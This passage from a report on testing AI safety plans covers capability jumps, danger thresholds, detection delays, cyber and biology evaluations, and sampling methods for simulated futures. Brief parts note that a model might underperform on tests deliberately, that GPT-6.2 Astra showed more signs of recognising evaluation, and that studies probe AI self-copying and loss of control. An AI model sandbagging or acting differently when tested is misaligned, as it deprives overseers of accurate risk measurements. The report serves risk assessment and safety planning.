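*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, makes the fullest argument for smooth progress. The company's safety approach rests partly on the assumption that general AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly with the inputs to AI development (computing power, data and research effort), which the paper calls approximate continuity.

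Shah and colleagues assume that AI capability grows roughly continuously with its inputs, but not with calendar time. If AI systems begin to do the research, research effort could multiply within months, and capability could rise sharply while still following its inputs. They see a significant chance of this. Approximate continuity is therefore less reassuring than its name suggests for a planner whose safeguards are scheduled by calendar date.

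They also accept sudden capability gains if no gain takes a model from incapable to reliable at a task in one step, if the gains are rare enough to deal with one by one, and if each stays within a narrow ability. They reason that a model with one outstanding skill usually still lacks others that a real attack would need.

Part of their evidence is historical. Grace and colleagues searched the history of technology for extreme discontinuities and found several that each equaled more than a century of earlier progress on some measure, but concluded that one in AI was fairly unlikely. Shah and colleagues suggest that such jumps are rare because, when thousands of people work on a problem, they divide it into parts. If progress needs every part, solving one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the parts can substitute for each other, gains on some offset disappointments on others.

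Other evidence comes from AI itself. A 2024 study by Owen, which Shah and colleagues cite, predicted scores on broad sets of benchmarks to within 20 percentage points when training compute grew tenfold. Ruan and colleagues found that one common factor explained much of the variation across eight benchmarks, and that this factor rose smoothly while compute grew by a factor of 100,000. These results fit the assumption, but an error of 20 points is wide for setting a trigger, since a model forecast to score 50 percent could score 30 or 70. The largest training runs grow about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, during which a developer might test several models.

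Epoch AI's index adds evidence from the period since Shah and colleagues wrote. The 13 record models all lie within 2.2 points, or about two months of progress, of a straight line that rises 14 points a year. Epoch AI fitted the line to those same models, so some closeness is guaranteed, but a series with large breaks would not fit this closely.

### The break of 2024

The trend broke just before that line begins. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress, fitting each curve to earlier data and scoring its predictions for the following six months. On three of the four measures, a pair of straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. Reasoning models started with a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models had.

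The one-off gain is the gap between the two lines on Epoch AI's index on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The new line was 4.7 points above the old one, which is roughly nine months of progress at the old rate of about 6 points a year.

Individual companies saw larger gaps when they changed methods. OpenAI's best earlier model scored 129.1, and o1-mini scored 136.6 37 days later. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scored 6.6 points more than the model the company had released 25 days before. Anthropic's first reasoning model beat its predecessor by 7.5 points, though it came four months later. At the old rate of progress, a developer that tested every two months would have expected gaps of 1 point.

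Shah and colleagues write that a new training technique could bring this sort of sudden improvement without replacing the whole approach to building AI, though they think it unlikely. A gain of 7 points is also modest by their standards, because it would not by itself make a model reliable at everything it used to fail at, but it could still push a model past a trigger.

The evidence for the break has limits. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, although Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can train models on the results. Abilities that are harder to check may not have accelerated in the same way. More frequent releases can also look like faster progress, but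 Epoch AI's conclusions held up when it filled in the days between releases to correct for this.

### Leaps in test scores

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which large language models had but small ones lacked, and which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small models. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that most of these sudden jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Many tests gave credit only for exactly correct answers.

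The reply rests on how errors compound over many steps. If an answer takes ten steps and a model gets each step right 70 percent of the time, it gets the whole answer right 3 percent of the time. At 90 percent a step, that rises to 35 percent, and at 99 percent a step, to 90 percent. Steady improvement on each step can therefore make the score jump. The jumps mostly disappeared when partly correct answers got partial credit.

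Later work reduced the disagreement further. Ruan and colleagues showed that some "emergent" abilities had looked sudden because the original study had very few models spread over an enormous range of sizes, and that a better method could predict these abilities. Shah and colleagues searched the literature for tasks on which a model had gone from guessing to more than 90 percent correct in one step. They found only a few, and the two they describe each involved at least about ten times more training compute. They also point out a weakness in the argument that smoother scoring removes the leaps. Researchers chose the smoother scoring after seeing the leap, and people often care about the all-or-nothing outcome. A cyberattack with nine of its ten steps right usually fails, so defenders will see nothing until the tenth step works.

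A test score can therefore jump while general capability rises at its usual rate. Epoch AI models each benchmark score as an S-shaped (logistic) function of its index, 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the model's index value, b is the index value at which a model scores 50 percent, and a is the steepness. On a hypothetical test with a steepness of 0.5, a model 5 points below b scores 8 percent, and one 2.5 points above b scores 78 percent. At the usual rate, models gain those 7.5 points in six months.

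Something like this may have happened on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in September on the standard setup, which the foundation uses for like-for-like comparisons. The same three models scored about 155, 162 and 167 on Epoch AI's index. A gain of about 12 points on the index, less than a year's progress on the trend, came with a gain of about 62 percentage points on ARC-AGI-3.

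Changing the software around a model can also cause a capability jump. *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*, from MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools, reports that the same Astra model scored 62.7 percent with the benchmark's standard interface and 99.9 percent with a different harness, the program that connects a model to its task. Shah and colleagues worry that someone outside the company that built a model will find a better way to use it after it is on sale, giving many users an ability that nobody has tested for safety. A plan that tests only new models would not call for new tests when this happens.

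People have worried most about jumps in cyberattack capability. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that two of that year's models had exceeded the trend on its cyber tasks. IFP, an American think tank, wrote in August 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had brought a significant jump in the cyber abilities of leading models. An analyst who set the range from the broad index alone would have found little sign of this jump, which matters because triggers usually concern particular dangers such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

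### AI systems that do AI research

Automated research is the most plausible way for gaps to become much larger than those on record. Its effect depends on how much of the work people still have to do. Suppose AI does a share s of the research k times as fast as people, and people do the rest at the old speed. Overall research speed then rises by a factor of 1/((1 − s) + s/k). If AI works ten times as fast, automating half the research makes the whole 1.8 times as fast. Automating three quarters makes it 3.1 times as fast, 90 percent 5.3 times, and all of it ten times. If the share AI can do rises steadily, research therefore speeds up only a little at first and much more near the end.

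Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, suggests treating a threefold acceleration of software progress (better algorithms, data and prompts) as a dangerous capability in itself. A company that used to halve the computing power it needed for a given capability every 12 months would then do so every four. Davidson thinks this acceleration would probably require AI to do more than 75 percent of research tasks, which agrees with the arithmetic above. He proposes a twofold acceleration as the warning sign, with companies measuring their progress every two months. He adds that the warning wouldn't help if a company went from twofold to threefold almost at once.

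Whether AI progress would keep speeding up once AI does the research is unknown. Shah and colleagues use a standard growth model in which AI does all the research with a fixed stock of computers. The efficiency of AI software, A, then grows at a rate proportional to A^(λ − β + 1), where λ measures how much extra research effort helps and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If λ/β is greater than 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. Erdil and colleagues estimated the ratio at 0.83 for computer chess, where the data are best, with a standard error of 0.15. In other fields the typical estimate was above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount. The model overestimates speed because it leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

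The best published measurement of acceleration so far comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and had unusually deep access to Anthropic. METR published its results in autumn 2026, and Zvi summarises them in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing research. It also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

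Anthropic had reported in September 2026 that it found no sustained twofold acceleration. The two findings differ less than they seem to, since METR's interval includes values well below two. METR's result is also more recent and uses models that Anthropic had not released. According to Zvi, the public models alone could instead fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times.

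Until recently, outside evidence pointed against an acceleration. IFP noted in August that Epoch AI's index showed no recent speed-up, although Anthropic's internal version put its Mythos models on a higher trend. *Epoch AI*, an outside writer's reference page on the organisation, explains that the two versions are hard to compare because Anthropic's uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and only a small overlap links them to the public data.

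*The Epoch Brief* reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Epoch AI's earlier trend gave about 168 for that date, with the upper end of its 90 percent prediction interval at about 174. Anthropic's best public score in June was 162.5, so the company gained 11.5 points in five months, or about 27 points a year. That is close to double the trend rate, but the comparison uses only two models, both of which set records.

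Jumps could also be smaller. IFP points out that full automation might only keep progress at its current speed, and that gains in areas with checkable answers might not carry over to messier work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks agents could complete on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October 2026. But automation was still patchy in October, when agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and only 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run and serve models.

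Davidson counts software progress and METR counts capability, so these estimates also need to be converted before they can go into a model. Shah and colleagues cite estimates that training compute grows fourfold a year, or two doublings, and that better algorithms add another 1.5 doublings, for a total of 3.5. Tripling the software part raises the total to 6.5, which is 1.9 times as fast. If Epoch AI's index follows this total, the acceleration that METR measured could already be near Davidson's danger level, not just at his warning sign. This calculation is rough, because the baselines differ and AI may not have caused all of the acceleration.

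### Choosing low, middle and high values

An analyst can turn all this into a range in five steps.

1. Choose a measure that follows the ability the plan is worried about. If only a broad index is available, widen the range, because narrow abilities move more abruptly.
2. Take the testing interval from the plan. A developer that tests unfinished models during training has a shorter interval than its release schedule suggests. A plan that includes a pause may have a longer one, since the next model can then be much further ahead.
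3. For the low value, multiply the interval by the slowest rate with recent precedent. On Epoch AI's index that is the 6 points a year of models before reasoning.
4. For the middle value, use the long-run rate of 15 points a year.
5. For the high value, use the fastest credible rate and add one break in the trend. Three times the long-run rate, at the top of METR's interval, is 45 points a year. For the break, 7 points is about what OpenAI gained when it changed methods, after subtracting ordinary growth.

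| Testing interval | Low gap | Middle gap | High gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 | 7.5 | 29.5 |
| 2 months | 1 | 2.5 | 14.5 |

More frequent testing cuts the low and middle gaps to a third but only halves the high one, which includes a break whose size doesn't depend on how often the developer tests.

The separate term for a break is justified because tripling the rate alone can set the high value too low. An analyst working in August 2024, with a rate of 6 to 8 points a year and a two-month interval, would have got a high value of only 3 or 4 points by tripling the rate, but OpenAI's next gap was 7.6 points. Adding a break to an already tripled rate is also reasonable because the two could easily happen together, for example if automated researchers found the next new method.

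In the simulation, the analyst should add the break to only one gap, at a date that varies between futures. With six-month testing, the other gaps in a fast future stay at 22.5 points. The invented example is simpler because J stays the same for every model in a given future.

The middle value is not a best guess for every company. For Anthropic, METR's estimate would imply a gap of about 15 points every six months. Running that value too makes sense because it shows roughly where between 7.5 and 29.5 a plan starts to fail.

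It is harder to say why the high value should not be higher. In IFP's most worrying case, jumps as large as the one at Claude Mythos happen every week or even every day, and nothing in the record rules this out. But a range with no limit would repeat the mistake of Dominitz and Manski's nihilist. A sensible compromise is to run the extreme case separately, state the mechanism it assumes, and check whether any plan does better than the others in it.

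The last check is for tests that have reached their maximum score. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra without its production safeguards on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 percent, up from 78.5 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The real improvement could be larger than that difference, and the test can't measure any further improvement. ExploitGym, a similar test, still can, since Astra scored 42.4 percent on it and Sol 30.3.

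Scores flatten well before 100 percent. On the invented test with a steepness of 0.5, a gain of 5 index points raises a model's score from 50 to 92 percent, and the next 5 points raise it only to 99. An analyst should distrust gaps computed from scores above about 90 percent and look for a harder test of the same ability. Broad indexes have a milder form of this problem, because fewer and fewer of their tests can distinguish the best models. Zvi's *AI #196*, from November 2026, reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A benchmark with a fixed list of solved problems can't measure an advance like that.

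Zvi's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models, which measures how badly they predict text and has no pass mark at which it would saturate. But base models have not yet been through the later stages of training. The 2024 break came with changes in those stages and with models that used more computing power on each answer, so someone tracking only perplexity could have missed it.

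## Setting the range for when dangerous abilities arrive

A range for capability jumps tells an analyst how fast models may climb, but not how far they have to climb before they can do serious harm. The arrival time of a dangerous ability depends on both. An analyst can estimate these two parts separately, along with a third that affects when the developer can react:

- the danger level, which is how capable a model must be before it has the ability
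- the speed at which successive models approach that level
- the detection delay, which is the time between the ability's arrival and the first test that reveals it

The time left until an ability arrives is roughly the distance to the danger level divided by the speed of progress. In the invented example, raising the danger level D from 60 to 90 points delays the ability by 36 months if each model gains 5 points (from month 72 to month 108), but by only 12 months if each gains 20 (from month 18 to month 30). Only the 12-month delay changes the result, because the schedule plan has its safeguards ready at month 24. With gains of 20 points, the plan fails if D is 60 and succeeds if D is 90, while with gains of 5 points it succeeds at either level.

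### The margin between arrival and safeguards

Whether the plan works depends on the margin, which is the date the dangerous ability arrives minus the date the safeguards are ready. In the fast future above, the margin is −6 months at 60 points and +6 months at 90. The plan fails if the ability arrives in 2035 and the safeguards are not ready until 2036, but it works if the ability arrives next year and the safeguards are already in place and effective. People whose arrival estimates differ by ten years may therefore agree on whether the plan works, if the margin has the same sign under both estimates.

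The margin also depends on what prompts the developer to start work. Suppose the safeguards take B months to build. If the developer starts in a fixed month S, the margin is the arrival time − S − B, and a better forecast of arrival is valuable. If the developer waits until a test reveals the ability, the margin is −(detection delay + B), so the developer is late by the same amount whether the ability arrives in 2027 or 2040.

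A developer can also start work on safeguards when it notices a warning sign, a weaker ability that should appear before the dangerous one. The margin is then the time between the two abilities, minus the delay in noticing the first, minus B. If the warning sign appears eight months ahead, the developer takes two months to notice it, and the work (B) takes seven months, the safeguards are a month late.

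OpenAI had a negative margin with its Astra model in 2026. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that after a few days of tests, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level in its safety framework. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed the rating and judged the safeguards good enough for release. The ability therefore arrived at least 25 days before the safeguards were ready, and probably earlier, since Astra presumably had it before the tests. OpenAI covered the gap by delaying parts of Astra's development and release, which a developer with a close rival may be less willing to do.

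### Where the danger level lies

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, gives one of the fuller public accounts of how to choose danger levels. (He is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.) A tripwire is an ability that would oblige a developer to have strong safeguards in place, and to delay if it did not. Karnofsky wants each tripwire to have a plausible route to harm, to need safeguards that are hard to build, to be specific enough to guide the design of tests, and to be likely to emerge fairly soon. The harm must also be very large, with a nontrivial likelihood of damage above $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of damage above $10 billion. He proposes six abilities:

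- advising a non-expert on how to make and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately resourced state programme to deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind
- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective
- raising a moderately resourced state's cyber operations to the level of the top intelligence services
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software vulnerabilities
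- automating or dramatically speeding up AI research itself

Karnofsky calls these educated guesses. To make them testable, he pairs them with "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests anyone could run within a year or so. For the first ability, the test might be whether a model can guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that fails an easier prerequisite test is probably below the danger level. A model that passes the limit eval may still be harmless in practice, but no practical test remains that could show this, so he thinks the developer should arguably act as if the ability were there. A simulation can likewise set the danger level at the point where a model passes the hardest available test.

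Companies' definitions leave more room for interpretation. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. People can reasonably disagree about how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a "hardened" one must be. OpenAI rated its later GPT-6.2 models Critical as well, but Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that neither model broke into a fully protected target in an evaluation by the firm Irregular, and that the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. Someone who reads the definition more strictly could set the danger level higher and expect models to reach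 it later.

Whether a model crosses a threshold can also depend on how testers count refusals. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model with the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but looser limits on what it will answer. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) gives its results on a test of hazardous biological knowledge, for which OpenAI treats 80 percent as indicating its "High" level, one below Critical. The model scored 78.3 percent with refusals counted as wrong and 85.0 percent with refusals counted as right. OpenAI uses the second method to estimate the ability that refusals might hide. GPT-6 Astra, which refused more often, scored 63.3 percent with refusals counted as wrong.

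The level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous also rises or falls with the strength of the world's defences. Karnofsky notes that controls on DNA synthesis could reduce the risk from a model that gives good advice on weapons, and that banks would respond to early AI fraud by investing in detection. So an analyst should test a plan with at least a low, a middle and a high danger level, and possibly one that changes during the test.

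### How tests find an ability late

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a small mathematical model of the detection delay. The model places every dangerous ability on a single scale of severity, y. The AI system's true level at time t is y_t, which nobody sees directly. Tests aimed above the true level never detect danger, so there are no false alarms. Tests aimed below it may miss the danger, and the test sensitivity, r(y), is the rate at which they detect danger near level y. The testers' estimate is the most severe danger that any test has shown, so it can be too low but never too high.

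If the sensitivity is a constant k, the probability that the tests have shown nothing at or above a threshold y\* is exp(−k(y_t − y\*)). This probability is 1 when the system reaches the threshold and falls as the system moves past it. On average, the estimate trails the true level by about 1/k.

The paper's example uses a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5. Tests with a sensitivity of 2 detect the crossing after 0.5 units of progress on average. Tests with a sensitivity of 0.5 detect it after about 1.5 units, with a chance of just under 10 percent of missing it altogether. In a second case, the testers run out of money for harder tests, so sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. The chance of a miss is still only about 10 percent if sensitivity below that level is 2, but it rises to exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or about 40 percent, if it is 0.5. If the threshold itself lies in the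 poorly tested region, the chance of a miss is above 80 percent for both sensitivities.

Bova and colleagues identify two ways testing can fail. Estimates of danger can become badly biased at higher levels, and testers can detect the crossing of a threshold late because they concentrate on abilities below it and run few tests above it. The first failure harms a developer that schedules its safeguards by extrapolating from past test results, while the second harms one that stops at a trigger. Concentrating all testing around the trigger helps the second developer but harms the first, because nobody sees the trend leading up to the threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between severe tests and tests near the current level.

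They also name two causes. The first is uncertainty about how capabilities develop, which makes it hard to know which tests to build. If danger rises along an S-shaped curve, for example, tests that suited the slow early part will be inadequate for the steep part. The second is competition between companies, which reduces the money and time for testing. In their simulation, generous early funding makes the tests accurate for a while. Then the systems become too capable for the tests, and the bias appears suddenly just past the threshold, after a period in which everyone had good reason to trust the results.

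The model uses no real data, and the numbers above are purely illustrative. The researchers who built it say they could not work out the sensitivity of real tests from published evaluations. The model also measures delay in units of progress, which the analyst has to divide by the speed of progress to get months. A delay of 1.5 units is nine months if a unit takes six months, and three months if it takes two. Faster progress shortens the delay in months, but the system is just as far past the threshold when testers notice.

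*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, by Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2024), describes a case in which testing underestimated a model's ability. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of a class of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71 percent on the first try and all of them with repeated attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can show that a model has an ability but can't show that it lacks one. A model might also underperform deliberately. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. That alone doesn't show that it held anything back.

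### Cyberattack abilities in 2025 and 2026

Cyber is the area with the best dated record. The table gives OpenAI's own ratings of its models.

| Date | Model | OpenAI's cyber rating |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High |
| February 2026 | First model treated as High | High |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | High |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | Critical not ruled out |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Critical |
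| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Critical |

The move from High to Critical took about seven months, and OpenAI had much more warning of High than of Critical. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent in November, and that the company was planning as though each new model could reach High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card* predicted that a model would reach High "in the near future", and one did about two months later. As for Critical, OpenAI reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. A month later, the company could not rule that out for Astra.

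The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a model's cyber ability by the length of the tasks it can complete alone, based on how long they take human experts. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, the estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Models must succeed 80 percent of the time and use at most 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A separate study by Lyptus Research, which worked with ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

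AISI's newest result, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, came on 1 December 2026. It covers AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models took control of the network in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra by September, so the forecast was wrong by at least four months.

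Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways in which the range was easier than a real target. The models' safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, one of Windows' main protections was disabled, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But AISI calls it "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Models with better tools or a larger budget might do more. These caveats make it uncertain whether the danger level had been reached, but the forecast was about this particular range, so it still failed.

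An ability arrives a second time when anyone can download a model that has it. AISI found that two leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the shorter gap holds for Astra's abilities, freely available models would have them between January and April 2027. Safeguards inside OpenAI can't help after that, so the date that matters is when defenders have fixed their systems.

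### Biological and other abilities

AI's progress towards being able to help make biological weapons looks slower, and the evidence is weaker. A randomized laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant uplift (extra success with AI help) from mid-2025 models. This is better evidence than a quiz score because it measures what people achieve in a laboratory, but a trial of this size can miss a moderate effect. Assuming two equal groups and a 50 percent success rate without AI, the success rate with AI would have to be about 72 percent for the trial to have a four-in-five chance of finding a significant difference. The models are also well over a year old. Anthropic later judged that its models had reached the first of its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, but not the next.

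OpenAI first rated a model High for biology in July 2025, and GPT-6.2 was still rated High in November 2026. Those 16 months without reaching Critical are more than twice as long as the step from High to Critical took in cyber. SecureBio, an independent group, tested GPT-6.2 Astra, including a version without biological safeguards. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up in ability. Zvi doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating in biology, but he isn't certain and worries that it could be hiding some of its ability.

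It is hard to tell whether AI systems already have abilities that could let them escape human control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies of eight relevant properties and found that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible". The two available studies on whether models can copy themselves and keep running without help had conflicting results. The studies cover systems only up to mid-2025, and it may be impossible to test the most dangerous abilities both realistically and responsibly. A range for these abilities should therefore include the possibility that they have already arrived.

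### Turning trends and forecasts into months

A doubling time gives an arrival time once the analyst chooses a starting point and a danger level. If models can now do tasks of length H, the danger level is a task of length H\*, and the doubling time is d, the time left is d × log₂(H\*/H). The Lyptus study found that leading models of early 2026 succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts about three hours. OpenAI's definition of Critical gives no task length, so an analyst working then would have had to guess one. The table shows the months to arrival for three guesses and the four published doubling times.

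| Danger level | 4.7 months | 5.7 months | 8 months | 9.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 8 | 10 | 14 | 17 |
| 40 hours | 18 | 21 | 30 | 37 |
| 160 hours | 27 | 33 | 46 | 56 |

Making the danger level 16 times longer adds four doublings, or 19 months at the fastest rate and 39 at the slowest. The table is a little rough because Lyptus and AISI used different success rates and token limits.

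A range of 8 to 56 months may not be cautious enough, because OpenAI reached its Critical level about seven months after its first High model. The comparison is imperfect, since no one knows what task length the rating corresponds to. Still, the table assumes smooth growth, and the models that AISI tested in the spring had already exceeded the trend. At the fastest rate, a single jump of two doublings would shorten the wait by 9.4 months, which is more than the wait in the top left cell. The range should therefore start with the next model the developer tests, unless there is specific evidence against it. OpenAI's practice of planning as though each new model could reach High has the same effect.

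The analyst should convert the dates in expert forecasts to months from the same starting point, check that each forecast concerns the same ability at the same danger level, and keep the earliest and latest credible ones. Averaging them would hide the disagreement that the simulation is meant to explore. The analyst should also give some weight to how accurate past forecasts were. In cyber, OpenAI's forecast of High was about right, while AISI's forecast about its range and its first doubling-time estimate were both too slow. Progress in biology has not been similarly surprising, so the cyber record does not justify shortening every range.

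The high end of the range matters less for some plans than for others. Suppose the safeguards need 12 months and the analyst chooses arrival times of 0, 18 and 56 months for the case above, giving margins of −12, +6 and +44 months. If the plan has a fixed safeguards date, replacing 56 with 100 doesn't change the result, because the plan succeeds either way. But when a plan holds back development until some safety condition is met, a late arrival means years of delay for little benefit, so the high end affects the result and the analyst should choose it carefully.

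### Arrival times that move together

A real plan has to deal with several dangerous abilities. It is a mistake to simulate them by drawing a separate arrival time for each one, though that is the simplest method, because the same progress brings them all closer. Suppose the invented example had a second ability at 90 points as well as the one at 60. The two would arrive in months 72 and 108 if each model gained 5 points, but in months 12 and 18 if each gained 40. Separate draws could pair month 12 with month 108, which is impossible because each model would have to gain both 40 points and 5 points.

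Barnett and Thiergart describe how one cause can produce several abilities at once, including both a dangerous ability and the one that was supposed to warn of it. One possible cause is a better way of drawing out what models can do. Karnofsky gives the most important one, AI that can do AI research, which could quickly lead to systems far better than people at weapons development, hacking and persuasion. If a biological ability is 30 months away at the current speed, and automated research arrives in month 12 and triples the speed, the remaining 18 months of progress take six and the ability arrives in month 18. Bova and colleagues add that one ability can unlock others, and that several together can be more dangerous than the same level of each alone.

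Drawing each ability's arrival date separately makes clusters of early arrivals look rare. Suppose each of three abilities arrives early in a quarter of the futures. If the draws are independent, all three are early in one future in 64, or about 16 in a sample of 1,000. If one cause determines all three dates, they are early together in 250. The same security staff and testers usually have to build the safeguards for every ability, so a developer that can cope with any one early arrival may be overwhelmed by three. An analyst searching a sample with only 16 such futures could easily dismiss them as stray cases.

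Treating the abilities as completely dependent would also be wrong, because cyber and biology move at different speeds. A reasonable compromise is to draw one overall speed for each simulated future, then give each ability its own danger level and a modest adjustment to that speed. The simulation should also include a switch for automated research that speeds up every ability from the date automated research arrives. Automated research might also help people build safeguards faster, so the date when safeguards are ready should depend on the same switch. Otherwise, the simulation will exaggerate how badly plans do in the fastest futures.

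## Searching the simulated futures for the conditions of failure

An analyst who has the plan's rules and a range for every uncertain factor can simulate the plan in many futures and put the results in a table. Each row describes one future, listing the value of each factor and then a 1 if the plan failed or a 0 if it worked. The conditions of failure that a search of this table can find depend on which futures the analyst ran.

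### Choosing which futures to run

The invented example includes every combination of its values, which is called a full grid. Larger models have too many combinations for this, so most analysts use a Latin hypercube sample.

To choose 1,000 futures this way, analysts divide each factor's range into 1,000 equal slices and draw one value from each slice. They shuffle each factor's values separately, then combine the first value of every factor into future 1, the second values into future 2, and so on. This spreads each factor's values evenly across its range, whereas purely random draws leave gaps. With ten random draws, for example, the chance that a given tenth of the range gets none is 0.9^10, or 35 percent.

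The shuffling can pair any value of one factor with any value of another, so analysts should sample quantities that could plausibly occur in any combination, such as the speed of progress and the danger level of each ability. The model should then calculate the arrival times from these quantities.

Every factor changes from one run to the next, because failures like the water agency's need several changes at once. The schedule plan can fail this way too. With a capability jump J of 10 and a danger level D of 90, the plan works because the ability arrives in month 54. It still works if J alone rises to 20 (month 30) or D alone falls to 60 (month 36). If both change, the ability arrives in month 18 and the plan fails.

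Analysts usually spread the runs evenly over the ranges because, under deep uncertainty, nobody has agreed probabilities to weight them by.

### How many runs are enough

The number of runs varies widely between published studies. The water study by Lempert and colleagues used 200 runs for six factors. *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes* (Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, 2016) used one set of 286 runs and another of 20,000, which covered 46 factors in a model of the European energy system.

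The number of runs needed depends mostly on how rare the failures are. Suppose a plan fails only when three conditions hold together, and each condition covers a quarter of one factor's range. The plan then fails in 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/64, of the futures. A sample of 200 would contain about three failures, too few to describe a pattern, while a sample of 2,000 would contain about 31.

Small samples also make the search itself unreliable. PRIM, the usual algorithm, repeatedly compares thin slices of the data and removes the one with the fewest failures. Arzamasov (2019), in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, shows that these slices soon contain very few runs. With N runs and slices that each hold a share α of the remaining data, a slice holds α(1 − α)^j × N runs after j removals. In a study with 882 runs and slices of 10 percent, the first slices hold about 88 runs each, but after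 20 removals they hold about 11. If half the futures in a slice truly fail, the typical error in the estimated failure rate is √(0.5 × 0.5/n) for a slice of n runs. That is about 5 percentage points for 88 runs and 15 for 11, so late in the search PRIM can easily remove the wrong slice. (A Latin hypercube sample usually has somewhat smaller errors than this formula gives.)

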